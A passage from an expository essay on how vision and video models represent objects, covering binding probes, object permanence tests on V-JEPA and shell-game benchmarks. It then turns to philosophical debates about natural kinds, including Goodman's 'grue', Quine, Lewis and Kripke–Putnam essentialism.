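| DINOv2-Small | match different views of a photograph | 86.7% | 51% |
| DINOv2-Base | same | 87.5% | 54% |
| DINOv2-Large | same | 90.2% | 64% |
| DINOv2-Giant | same | 88.8% | 59% |
| Supervised | predict a human label for the image | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | match images with captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% |

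DINOv2-Large, the supervised model, CLIP and MAE are large vision transformers with similar designs, so the differences between them probably come mostly from training. Li and colleagues suggest that matching views favours binding because the views often contain the same objects.

The quadratic probe might link two patches only because it recognizes both as parts of a car. To check this, Li and colleagues built a second probe that estimates the probability that each patch belongs to each class, then computes the chance that two patches share a class. From the middle layers on, it did worse than the quadratic probe. They also tested a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe could tell the identical cars apart, but in later layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. Li and colleagues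 prove that such a network can distinguish identical patches only by their position. Position became harder to read from the representations at around the depth where the probe began treating the cars as one object.

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues took the component that the probe reads in layer 18 of DINOv2-Large and shuffled it among the patches of each image, so that a patch of the letter might carry the component of a patch of the cup. They then retrained a simple read-out that outlines individual objects. The overlap between its outlines and the true ones fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the error on the network's own training task rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave every patch the average component of its true object, the overlap rose to 37.0%. This suggests that the component matters, but Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that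 binding causes better performance. Shuffling adds false information as well as removing true information, and it might have done damage unrelated to objects.

### How far binding reaches

The figure of 90.2% mixes easy pairs with hard ones. Two patches picked at random from one object usually lie close together, so a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, held the size of the object roughly fixed and varied the distance $d$ between the two patches. The probability that the probe gave to "same object" fell with distance, approximately as

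$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the distance over which the first term shrinks to 37% of its value, and $c$ is the value at which the probability levels off. In one test on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest patches to 0.44 for those more than fifteen patches apart, with $\lambda$ at about 5.5 patches and $c$ at about 0.43. The figures for CLIP were similar. The decline appeared with three kinds of probe, though its size varied among them.

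Accuracy is lowest for large objects, because more of their patches are far apart. On pairs of patches from the same object, accuracy fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. The robot's envelope, at thirty patches, is between these sizes.

The probe also has trouble telling apart two objects of the same class. It was 12 to 13 points less accurate at recognizing that two patches came from different objects when both objects were envelopes, for example, than when one was an envelope and the other a cup. The gap remained when Singal compared pairs at equal distances, or objects of equal size. A classifier that used only the similarity of the two patches' representations had a smaller gap, 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. So the trained probe uses information beyond raw similarity, but part of that information is class, which doesn't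 help a robot pick one envelope out of a pile of envelopes.

It is not clear where in the network this happens. In Li and colleagues' constructed image, the identical cars merge in the late layers, whereas Singal finds the largest same-class gap in DINOv2 at mid-depth (13.5 points) and the smallest at the output (4.0). The first result comes from a single image and the second from only four layers, so neither is conclusive.

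Singal calls the decline "close to expected", since neighbouring patches tend to have similar features anyway, and puts more weight on the floor of 0.43. But that floor is hard to interpret. Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a probe with no information would give about 0.5, which is above the floor. The floor would count as evidence of binding only if the probe gave a lower probability to patches that are equally far apart but on different objects.

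Singal's results show that much of DINOv2's 90.2% accuracy comes from pairs of patches that are close together, so the score can't mean that DINOv2 represents whole objects nearly perfectly. But nearness can't fully explain the score, because MAE also receives the position of every patch, and Singal's probe did little better than chance on MAE. DINOv2 and CLIP have learned something about which patches go together that MAE has not, even if what they learned works best over short distances and between objects of different classes.

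### Mixed-up objects and wrong counts

A network can represent which features belong to the same object but lose some of this binding information before it produces an answer. In DINOv2-Large, Huang and colleagues recovered 92.2% of the binding information from the full set of patches, but only 48.5% from the single summary representation that the network also computes for each image. A system that uses only the summary is missing about half of the information it needs to tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle.

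Vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, generally receive all the patches, but they also mix objects up. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model. In one task, the model has to find, for example, a green T among fifty letters, some green and some Ts. Its representations of two letters were partly alike if the letters shared a colour or a shape, as expected if the model codes colour and shape separately. During the search, its attention went mainly to wrong letters that shared the target's colour or shape. Separate codes let a network represent new combinations of features, but they interfere with each other when many objects share features.

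Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained the model to write down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. For counting, they trained it on images with up to ten objects and tested it on images with eleven to fifteen. It still counted well on the test images, while a version trained to answer immediately fell to 0% accuracy. In Molmo, another model trained to point to objects by writing their coordinates, they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, which made Molmo more likely to write the other object's coordinates. The written list therefore depends on an internal search that takes objects one at a time, much as in Treisman's theory.

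The best models of late 2026 seldom fail on simple pictures, but when they fail on easy questions, the cause is usually visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try, while individual people, tested on a quarter of the questions, scored 90.8%. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and 23% were miscounts. In 173 of 303 counting failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Longer reasoning helped little on visual tasks. With high instead of low reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 42.4 points higher on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only 3.1 points higher on visual ones.

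These categories do not isolate binding, because a model that miscounts the keys on a ring may have merged two overlapping keys, counted one twice or missed one.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores. The best of the eight models tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved 27.5% of the counting questions in at least one of three tries. One question asks how many rings in a picture have the same colour as a marked ring. The correct answer is 106, and the model answered 56, 78 and 121. Su and colleagues removed questions that were already easy for models, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so neither result shows how often models go wrong in everyday use.

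Vision-language models seem to rely on location when they correctly bind features to objects. Assouel and colleagues found that these models keep track of objects through spatial indices, which are internal labels for where an object is, regardless of what it looks like. They also traced binding errors to failures of these indices.

The same problem arises when language models process names. If a text mentions that Alice lives in Shanghai and Bob lives in Lima, the model has to match each person to the right city. Li and colleagues describe work by Feng and Steinhardt (2023), who found that language models link a person to an attribute by adding matching codes to their representations. Researchers can make the model swap the two cities by editing these codes.

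### Objects or amalgams of features

Some philosophical critics draw on W. V. Quine to argue that networks which learn by similarity do not represent objects at all. A child who has learned the word "water" can recognize more water, but the word does not divide water into units. To master a sortal such as "apple", the child must also learn to count apples and to recognize the same one again. Quine thought this requires an apparatus of identity and quantification, which includes plurals, pronouns, "same", "another" and "every". Without it, a speaker can respond to apple-like stuff but cannot refer to apples, and is left with what Quine called "half-entities".

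The critics argue that a network only groups inputs by similarity, with later layers grouping the results of earlier ones. Unlike similarity, numerical identity does not come in degrees, so a letter and its photocopy are two things however alike they look. On this view, adding layers never yields identity, only amalgams of similar features. Edmund Husserl raised a related objection to earlier theories of how people form concepts. Things are alike in many respects, so anyone who groups them by likeness must already have a respect in mind, such as being red or triangular, and that is the concept the grouping was meant to explain. The critics conclude that networks need a second system of discrete symbols. They are discussing convolutional networks, an older design that pools neighbouring features, but the argument would also apply to vision transformers if these group patches only by similarity.

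The probe data offer a way to test this. If patch A is on the same object as patch B, and B is on the same object as C, then A must be on the same object as C. Similarity doesn't always carry over this way, since a row of paint samples can run from red to yellow even though each sample looks almost like the next. Singal's results show a similar pattern, in that the probe tends to link neighbouring patches along a large object but not the patches at opposite ends. Together with the confusion between objects of one class, this suggests that the signal is closer to an amalgam of features than to an object in Quine's sense.

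The two identical cars are harder for the critics to explain. Grouping patches by similar appearance would merge the cars, but the middle layers kept them apart by position. The critics could reply that position is just another way patches can be similar, but Xu and Carey's ten-month-olds also used position when they expected two identical toys behind two screens. Those infants had hardly any of the words in Quine's apparatus, so if they represented two objects, representing objects does not require the whole apparatus.

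Slots and binding codes fit the argument even less well. Two slots can hold almost the same description and remain separate, and the code that links a city to Alice works for any city. This is far less than Quine's full apparatus, but it serves some of the functions of "another" and "same".

A program could also turn graded scores into a strict grouping by linking all neighbouring patches whose score is above some threshold and treating everything connected by links as one object. This would join the two ends of a long envelope, but a single false link between two overlapping envelopes would merge them. Neither Li and colleagues nor Singal shows that the later layers of a vision transformer do anything like this. A single photograph also can't show whether a network represents an object as the same one after it has gone out of view and come back.

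## What video models keep of an object they can no longer see

Suppose the resident puts her letter in a box, closes the lid and carries the box into another room. To protect the letter, the robot needs three separate abilities. It has to follow the letter while it is in view, expect that the letter still exists and is moving with the box once the lid is closed, and tell whether a sheet of paper someone later takes out of the box is the same letter. A system could follow visible things perfectly and have no expectation about hidden ones, or it could expect a letter in the box and still accept a photocopy as the original.

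Most research on video models concerns the second ability, and it borrows the violation-of-expectation method from the study of infants.

### Surprise as prediction error

The model that researchers have tested most is V-JEPA, from Meta. In training, a program covers large blocks of a short video clip. An encoder turns the visible patches into representations, and a second network, the predictor, uses them to estimate the representations of the covered patches. A target encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the correct answers. Its weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's weights. Training reduces

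$$\lVert\, p(f(V_{\text{visible}})) - \bar{f}(V)_{\text{hidden}} \,\rVert_1,$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $p$ the predictor, $\bar{f}$ the target encoder, and the bars add up the absolute differences. Since the model predicts representations and not pixels, the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the flicker of leaves.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, turned this error into a measure of surprise. They gave the model $C$ frames starting at time $t$ and had it predict the next $M$:

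$$S_t = \lVert\, p(f(V_{t:t+C})) - \bar{f}(V_{t:t+C+M}) \,\rVert_1,$$

where only the $M$ future frames count in the comparison. They averaged $S_t$ over each video of a matched pair and counted the model as correct if the impossible one had the higher average, so guessing would score 50%.

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes in which objects vanish, jump or change shape, often behind a screen. It scored 66% on GRASP, which covers more physical principles, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. Untrained networks, a model that predicts pixels, and two vision-language models of the time, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all scored near chance.

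Results vary widely between principles, which the averages don't show. In a more detailed test with a smaller V-JEPA, Garrido and colleagues found clear gains over untrained networks for object permanence, continuity and shape constancy, but no significant gain for colour constancy, solidity or collisions on GRASP, or for gravity or solidity on InfLevel. The InfLevel failures are partly due to the test, because both tasks depend on an earlier event that shows what the objects are like, and the model's input did not include it.

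A V-JEPA model trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on every IntPhys principle. Garrido and colleagues conclude that intuitive physics "does not require hardwired core knowledge", meaning the inborn systems for representing objects that Spelke and others attribute to infants. For networks this seems right, because nobody built a notion of an object into V-JEPA. The result is much weaker evidence about infants. The training run processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model went through those 128 hours about two thousand times. The researchers also chose the number of context frames that gave the best score for each principle, or on IntPhys took the lowest surprise across several context lengths, whereas infants are not tuned to the test.

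### A harder test and a child's view

IntPhys scenes are plain, and their objects are seldom hidden for long. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with realistic scenes, longer occlusions and a camera that sometimes turns away and back. It tests permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure). The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls towards a brick or along an empty path, and then either bounces or goes straight on. Going straight on is impossible with the brick there and normal without it, so a model can't succeed by always preferring one kind of motion.

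V-JEPA 2, the successor model, did best of the prediction models with 57.5%. The best vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%, and people scored 96.4%. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) trained probes on the representations in a larger version of V-JEPA 2 to tell possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos. The probes were right 57.9% of the time on scenes outside the training set, hardly better than V-JEPA 2's 57.5%. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) probed models that generate video, using the easier IntPhys and InfLevel benchmarks. Probes averaged 81.3% on WAN, one of these models, and 71.4% on a version of V-JEPA 2. However, probe accuracy doesn't measure a model's surprise, and the information a probe reads may have no effect on the model's prediction error.

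Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, got a far higher score on IntPhys 2, 93.3% on pairs of videos, with networks trained on still images. They ran each frame through a network separately, traced how the representation moved from frame to frame, and picked the video with the more irregular path. Their measures compare at most three neighbouring frames at a time, and nothing in the method stores an object that went behind a wall two seconds ago. A model could therefore score well on IntPhys 2 without remembering anything hidden.

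Infants learn from what happens in front of them, so the right kind of video might matter more than the amount. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes a V-JEPA model trained on SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by young children. According to its abstract, the model performed comparably to the leading models on IntPhys 2 with 0.01% of their training data. The study concludes that neither more video nor more childlike video is enough for current designs to learn intuitive physics. But the leading models were themselves close to chance, so the result is little evidence of how much the model learned from the children's recordings.

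### Surprise in the wrong place

A higher error for the impossible video would be better evidence if the extra error arose where the impossible thing happened. To check this, Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches and moments at which two paired videos diverge. They trained their own V-JEPA on BabyView, another collection of head-camera recordings, and tested it on 150 pairs. Early in training, the overall error and the error in the marked patches gave different results on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. In 19 of these, the model was right only because of errors elsewhere in the picture. (It was right on fewer than half of the pairs by either measure.) By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs. The problem was larger for the model trained on SAYCam when it was tested on continuity, where its accuracy fell from about 80% to 54% when only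 the marked patches counted.

Even when a video model's prediction error rises at an impossible event, the violation of physics may not be the cause. Hristov and colleagues rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. A real ball would stop on the platform and keep falling through the opening, but V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both settings. A test with only the opening would have suggested that the model had learned about gravity, while a test with only the platform would have suggested that it expected balls to pass through solid surfaces. A single error threshold for classifying clips as impossible was right 80.7% of the time over the opening and 27.1% of the time on the platform.

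### What the predictor puts behind the gap

Surprise scores are therefore an indirect way to find out whether a model keeps information about a hidden object. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, looked at the prediction itself. They rendered pairs of worlds in which a ball rolls along a row. The two worlds are identical until the ball vanishes in one and rolls on in the other. After that, they differ only in the strip along the ball's path.

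From that moment, they removed the strip from the input of V-JEPA 2 and let the predictor fill it in. They also had the encoder represent the strip in each complete world. If the predictor fills the gap with something close to the world that has the ball, it has kept the ball. They measured this with a signed distance,

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{present}}\rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}}\rVert_1},$$

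where $\hat{z}$ is the prediction and the other two terms are the encoder's representations of the strip with and without the ball. Suppose the prediction is 0.50 from the absent world and 0.46 from the present one, and the two worlds are 0.40 apart. Then $e = 0.1$, and the prediction counts as "present". Xie and Alanwar call the method a belief probe, although it compares distances and, unlike an ordinary probe, needs no training. They repeated it for 60 scenes and for each step of 0.27 seconds, which is two frames.

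In the middle-sized of the three released models, the prediction was nearer the present world in 92% of scenes at the first step and in none at the second. The smaller and larger models were at 0% and 17% at the second step. The models did better when the ball had stopped before it was hidden. From about half a second on, the middle-sized model kept the ball in 41% of scenes on average, and the others in 16% and 13%. These results are still poor, since copying the last visible representation would have scored 97% to 98%.

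The result depends on how much else is visible. V-JEPA's training covers a block for the whole clip and hides about 90% of the picture, whereas the main test hides only one strip, from the event on. When Xie and Alanwar had the ball roll into a block covered throughout the clip, the models kept it slightly longer but still lost it within half a second. When they also hid 90% of the surroundings, the middle-sized model kept it for 1.1 seconds, while the other two still lost it within 0.3 seconds. Xie and Alanwar hypothesize that when most of the picture is visible, the predictor can fill a gap from what surrounds it at that instant and makes little use of earlier frames. Consistent with this, letting the ball reappear at the end of the clip changed the prediction only in the step just before it came back.

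"Lost" is also a little too strong, because the middle-sized model's prediction at the second step still held a trace of the ball. Between the first two steps, $e$ went from +0.014 to −0.030, a small change that crossed zero. When no ball had ever been drawn, $e$ at the second step was lower, at −0.094. The trace was just too weak to bring the prediction closer to the world with the ball than to the one without it.

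The encoder has the information that the predictor fails to use. A trained probe read the ball's presence from the encoder's representations with an accuracy of 1.00, even when the ball was only a few pixels wide. In another version, a visible box closed over the ball and moved off. For the next 3.5 seconds, a probe could tell from the representation of the closed box whether the ball was inside, with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. When the predictor had to fill in the inside of the box as it opened, the encoder's probe found a ball there in 2% of scenes after half a second, and in none after longer delays. The encoder processes all the frames of a clip together, including those in which the ball was still in view, so its information about the hidden ball isn't a lasting memory. With film of a real hand closing on a coin, even the encoder mostly lost the information about the coin.

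Other designs have similar gaps. VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels, kept almost no information about the hidden object. Cosmos, which predicts a video piece by piece, kept track of a ball in a still box for over two seconds, but lost it when the box moved. V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos both failed when the hidden object moved, as the resident's letter does when it is carried into the next room.

### A cheap fix and a misleading score

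Xie and Alanwar largely repaired this in less than an hour on one graphics processor. They kept the encoder fixed and trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on computer-generated scenes in which balls go into boxes that later open. Before this training, it had predicted the ball inside a moving box in at most 5% of scenes. Afterwards it did so in all of them, and it still predicted an empty box when no ball had gone in. With natural video as the background, it predicted the ball in 85% to 97% of scenes.

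The predictor may have learned something cruder than object permanence. In the strip test, when the last frames showed the ball was gone, the retrained predictor kept filling the gap with a ball in 65% to 100% of scenes for 1.6 seconds. The training scenes also came from the same program as the test scenes.

The new training raised the model's score on the original IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether the box lesson caused this gain, the researchers trained other copies on scenes without it. In one set the objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in a third every object jumped to a random place in every frame. The table shows the IntPhys scores under two ways of computing surprise, and how often the predictor kept a hidden ball.

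| Training scenes | IntPhys, two context frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise over context lengths | Moving ball kept after 1.07 s | Ball kept in a closed box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% | at most 5% (moving box) |
| Balls in boxes | 93.3% | 91.4% | not reported | 100% |
| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% | at most 30% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% | at most 30% |
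| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% | at most 30% |

The higher score did not require the box lesson. Under the first scoring rule, the model trained only on motionless scenes scored five points higher than the one trained on jumping objects, although it was much worse at keeping a moving ball. Under the second rule, the two scored about the same. Some of the improvement probably came from training on simple computer graphics, since even training on objects that never persisted from one frame to the next raised the score.

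The two measures diverged further in the experiments with real hands. A predictor trained on clips of hands with coins learned to predict a coin when a hand reopened if the hand had held one earlier, even when the coin had been taken out before the hand closed. Training the encoder as well, with examples of removed coins, eliminated this shortcut. The new model predicted a coin in all eight unseen clips where there should have been one, and in none of the clips where the coin had been removed or had never been there. Yet two training runs of this model scored 27.2% and 30.6% on IntPhys, well below chance. These are small samples from one family of models, and Xie and Alanwar could not reproduce the published scores under the second rule. Still, an IntPhys score, whether high or low, is poor evidence of whether a model keeps track of hidden objects.

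Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, trained video-generating models on a much larger scale. They wrote 150 programs that each produce thousands of short scenes, and had models continue a scene from its midpoint. In one program's scenes, two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places, and each must reopen with its own object inside. A model that tracks objects by screen position will get this wrong. When people compared the videos, the model trained on 1.5 million scenes from these programs ranked first among the four continuation models and third of 14 overall. However, the test scenes came from the same 150 programs, and a ranking by human preference doesn't measure how often the boxes reopened with the right objects inside.

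### Which cup is it?

Shell games test sameness more directly. Someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups and shuffles them. To find the ball, a viewer has to know which cup covered it, and can tell only from the paths the cups took.

*Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 50 computer-generated cup games, 50 computer-generated card games in which the viewer must follow a queen turned face down, and 107 filmed cup games. Guessing would get a third of them right. Open models from eight families, some with hundreds of billions of parameters, got 22% to 40% of the generated games right, and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. GPT-5.5 got 94% of the generated cup games and 96% of the card games right, but only 68.2% of the filmed games. GPT-6.1 solved every generated game and 92.5% of the filmed ones. It still got 91.3% right when the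 films were mirrored, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

The weaker models can identify which cup the ball goes under, but they lose track of that cup during the shuffle. Yang and colleagues added a separate tracking program that numbers the cups and follows each one. They then asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, which numbered cup the ball was under just after it was hidden, and read that cup's final position from the tracker. Accuracy on the generated cup games rose from 28% to 100%. When they drew the same numbers on the video but asked where the ball was at the end, accuracy stayed at 28%. The tracker follows every cup but has no information about which one hides the ball, so it also needs the model. On filmed games the combination reached only 51.4%, often because the tracker lost a cup or the model picked the wrong one. Adding the tracker lowered GPT-6.1's accuracy from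 92.5% to 71.0%.

So at least one general-purpose model can now keep track of identical things through a shuffle. Its developer has not published its weights, so outside researchers can't check whether it contains anything like an object file. The games also test only one aspect of numerical identity. The cups stay in view most of the time, and a viewer can solve the game by following their paths, without knowing what a cup is.

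### Running the duck and the ball on a network

In Xu and Carey's task, by contrast, the path doesn't show whether there is one toy or two, so the observer has to infer two from the difference between a duck and a ball. None of these studies has tested a video model this way. The shape-constancy test in IntPhys shows an object changing shape, so it doesn't measure how many objects a model predicts.

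In the closest test, Internò and colleagues used scenes in which one object goes behind a screen and two come out, or two go in and one comes out. One of their image networks produced a signal that tracked the number of objects once they were back in plain view, but this signal fell to almost nothing while the objects were hidden. In recordings from human brains, a signal linked to the number of remembered objects persisted while they were hidden.

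A proper version would show a video model the duck and the ball in turn and then reveal one toy or two. It would also need a baseline with no preceding event, since a picture of two toys may be harder to predict than a picture of one. The measure could be the shift from baseline used for infants, with prediction errors in place of looking times. A positive value would suggest that the events had led the model to expect two toys. Given the results with the falling ball, it would be wise to check also whether the model's prediction behind the screen is closer to a world with one toy or with two. The model would also need a longer memory than V-JEPA's, which covers three or four seconds.

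The most informative test would compare a model's response to a duck and a ball with its response to two balls that differ in colour and pattern. Twelve-month-olds expect two objects when the kinds differ, but not when only properties like these do. A model that expected two objects in both cases would be responding to any visible difference. However, the experimenter has to decide which differences are differences of kind. In infant studies adults make that decision, and a network may distinguish kinds differently.

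## What makes a grouping a natural kind

A network that sorted toys by colour would put a red ball and a green ball in different kinds, while the experimenters who test infants would put them in the same kind. Philosophers ask whether anything about the toys makes the network's grouping wrong, or only different. If no grouping is wrong in this sense, a learner has no correct boundaries between kinds to find.

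### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this question its best-known form in the 1950s. His chapter *The New Riddle of Induction* starts from David Hume's point that "what has happened imposes no logical restrictions on what will happen". Hume thought that people predict by habit, expecting patterns they have seen to continue. Goodman noticed that people form such habits for only some of the patterns in what they observe, and that extending different patterns leads to conflicting predictions.

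To show this, he invented the word "grue". Choose a future date $t$, say 1 January 2036, and let $O(x)$ mean that someone observes $x$ before $t$. Then

$$\text{grue}(x) \iff \big(O(x) \wedge \text{green}(x)\big) \vee \big(\neg O(x) \wedge \text{blue}(x)\big).$$

An object can be grue without changing colour. An emerald in a shop window today is grue because it is green and someone has already seen it. An emerald that miners first dig up in 2040 will be grue if it is blue.

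Suppose jewellers have examined 10,000 emeralds, all before 2036, and found every one green. Call something "grue" if it is first examined before 2036 and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. The emeralds are all grue as well as green, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" each have 10,000 cases in their favour. But the first predicts that an emerald first examined in 2040 will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. Examining more emeralds before 2036 won't help, because each green one will fit both generalizations. The two inferences also have the same form, so a purely formal rule that allows one will allow the other. Anyone who expects a green emerald in 2040 therefore has to explain why "green" is the better predicate. Goodman calls the better predicates "projectible", meaning that observed cases are good evidence about unobserved ones.

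The household robot has the same problem. It could sort the unlabelled items in $2^{980}$ ways. For example, it could use the resident's label for each item she has labelled, and count any other item as a keepsake only if it is made of china. That rule fits all her labels.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on which words one starts with. Suppose "bleen" applies to blue things observed before $t$ and to green things not observed before $t$. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before $t$, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. The philosopher Richard Swinburne objected that people can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but need the date to tell whether it is grue. This difference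 between the predicates is real, but it comes from what human eyes respond to, and it doesn't explain why emeralds should fit the predicate that is easier for people to apply.

Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many successful predictions and have never used "grue". Every successful prediction about green emeralds so far would also have succeeded with "grue", so the difference lies in which word people have used and not in the emeralds. If Goodman is right, the correct kinds for a learner to find are the ones its community already uses.

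### Quine's answer

*Millikan's Historical Kinds* quotes Bertrand Russell's example that half a dozen barking seals are enough to convince most people that seals bark. Russell explains that people are persuaded in advance that either all seals bark or none do, because they take seals to be a kind. By contrast, someone who meets half a dozen men in a room and finds that they are all third sons learns nothing about whether the seventh is one.

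W. V. Quine applied the same idea to emeralds in his essay "Natural Kinds". Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue. Green things therefore form a kind, and grue things do not. Quine thought that people are born with standards of similarity shaped by natural selection, since animals that group things badly predict badly. In a passage quoted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that these standards change as a person grows up and eventually give way to scientific ones. Khalidi's *Naturalizing Kinds* gives Quine's example of a standard that scientists have abandoned, colour, which is "king in our innate quality space" but "undistinguished in cosmic circles". Chemists compare substances by their molecules, and biologists compare animals by their ancestry or genes. Quine expected each mature science to define its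 own standard of similarity, after which no one would need a general one.

Colour may not dominate our sense of similarity even at the start of life. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), written from an artificial intelligence perspective, points out that children find "apple" easier than "yellow". The infants in Wilcox's experiments likewise used shape to tell objects apart about seven months before they used colour. The paper suggests that AI researchers should evade puzzles about natural kinds instead of solving them. A baby doesn't consider the awkward hypotheses because it has no language to state them in. A robot's language could have similar limits, but whoever designed that language would then have chosen the robot's kinds.

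Natural selection can't explain why people were right to prefer green to grue. Up to now, an animal that expected green leaves and an animal that expected grue ones would have made the same predictions and survived equally well. Selection favours standards of similarity that have worked, and Quine has to assume that they will keep working. He was trying to explain how people come to be good at prediction, and did not claim to have justified their predictions.

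His account also needs a clear notion of similarity, and he never found one. A kind can't be defined as a set whose members are more like each other than any outsider is like all of them, because some sets that fit this definition aren't kinds. Goodman's counterexample is the set of all things that are red and round, red and wooden, or round and wooden. Any two members share at least one of the three features, and any outsider shares none of them with at least one member, but no one would call this set a kind. Counting shared properties doesn't help either, because if every set of things corresponds to a property, any two things share any number of properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains.

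### Better and worse properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), the central text on this view, David Lewis accepted that properties are this plentiful but concluded that some must be more natural than others. For Lewis, being grue is as much a property as being green, but it is less natural. Naturalness comes in degrees, with perfectly natural properties at the top. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* illustrates this with negative charge, which may be perfectly natural, and the property of being either negatively charged or part of a spoon, which is much less natural.

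The main argument for the distinction is that it has many uses. Philosophers have used it to explain what similarity is, which generalizations are laws of nature, which inductions are good and what people's words refer to. On Lewis's account of reference, if people's use of a word fits several possible meanings, the more natural ones are better candidates. Sceptics reply that an unexplained ranking of properties only labels the original puzzle without solving it.

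According to *Naturalness of Properties*, Lewis counted only the properties of basic physics as perfectly natural and explained everyday ones, such as being an animal, in terms of them. A common way to rank the other properties is by the length of their shortest definition in perfectly natural terms. By this measure, "green" is more natural than "grue". Green things reflect light for many different physical reasons, so the definition of "green" is long, but the definition of "grue" is longer because it includes that definition, a similar one for "blue" and a date.

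Animals are a harder case for Lewis's view, which ranks a property as more natural the more easily it can be defined in terms of particles. "Contains an odd number of electrons" is easy to define this way, but no one could write out such a definition of "animal". The electron property should therefore be more natural, yet biologists learn a great deal from knowing that something is an animal and nothing from knowing that it has an odd number of electrons. Lewis's view does imply a single correct ranking for every learner, whatever its interests, but that ranking is most reliable for electrons and gives little guidance about persons.

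### Hidden essences

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a theory of how everyday words such as "gold" and "water" get their meaning. As Laporte summarizes it in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, people pick out some samples, name the kind the samples belong to, and later discover its essence, the property that makes something a member. The name covers the same things throughout, even when people's theories about them change completely.

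Putnam argued for this by imagining a planet, Twin Earth, whose rivers and seas contain a drinkable liquid that looks and tastes exactly like water but consists of a different molecule, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Most people judge that this liquid isn't water. If they are right, looking and behaving like water isn't enough to make something water. Kripke argued that the familiar appearance isn't necessary either. If the yellow colour of gold turned out to be an optical illusion, people would conclude that gold isn't yellow, not that there is no gold. Something is gold because its atomic number is 79, which people didn't know for most of the time they have used the word.

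This theory gives a learner the most definite target. Chlorine atoms have 17 protons and argon atoms have 18, with no atom in between, so the boundary between them is sharp and does not depend on anyone's interests. The theory also implies that a learner could match every human label and still have the wrong boundary, because the labels could be wrong. For example, a system trained on jewellers' judgments of gold before modern chemistry would have learned their mistakes.

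Jade is a problem for the theory of naming because the samples people called "jade" came from two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The stones themselves don't determine whether the name should apply to one mineral, both or neither, and people chose to keep using it for both. Nathan Salmon objected more generally that the argument about water needs the premise that two samples are the same substance only if they have the same chemical structure. That premise already implies that water has a chemical essence, so the theory of naming has not proved it.

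Chemical kinds also conflict with Xu's assumption that an object cannot change its kind. A nucleus of neptunium-239 can emit an electron, gain a proton and become plutonium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is reasonable to describe this as a single nucleus changing its kind. The assumption works for ducks and balls because they don't turn into each other, a fact that an infant must either learn from experience or be born expecting.

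Living things fit the theory worst. Biologists have found no stretch of genes that all members of a fruit fly species share and no other animal has. If something exactly like a cat evolved independently on another planet, most biologists would not call it a cat, because it would share no ancestors with cats. Some philosophers answer that a species' essence is its ancestry. Others conclude that a species is a single, scattered individual with organisms as its parts, rather than a kind.

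### Properties that causes hold together

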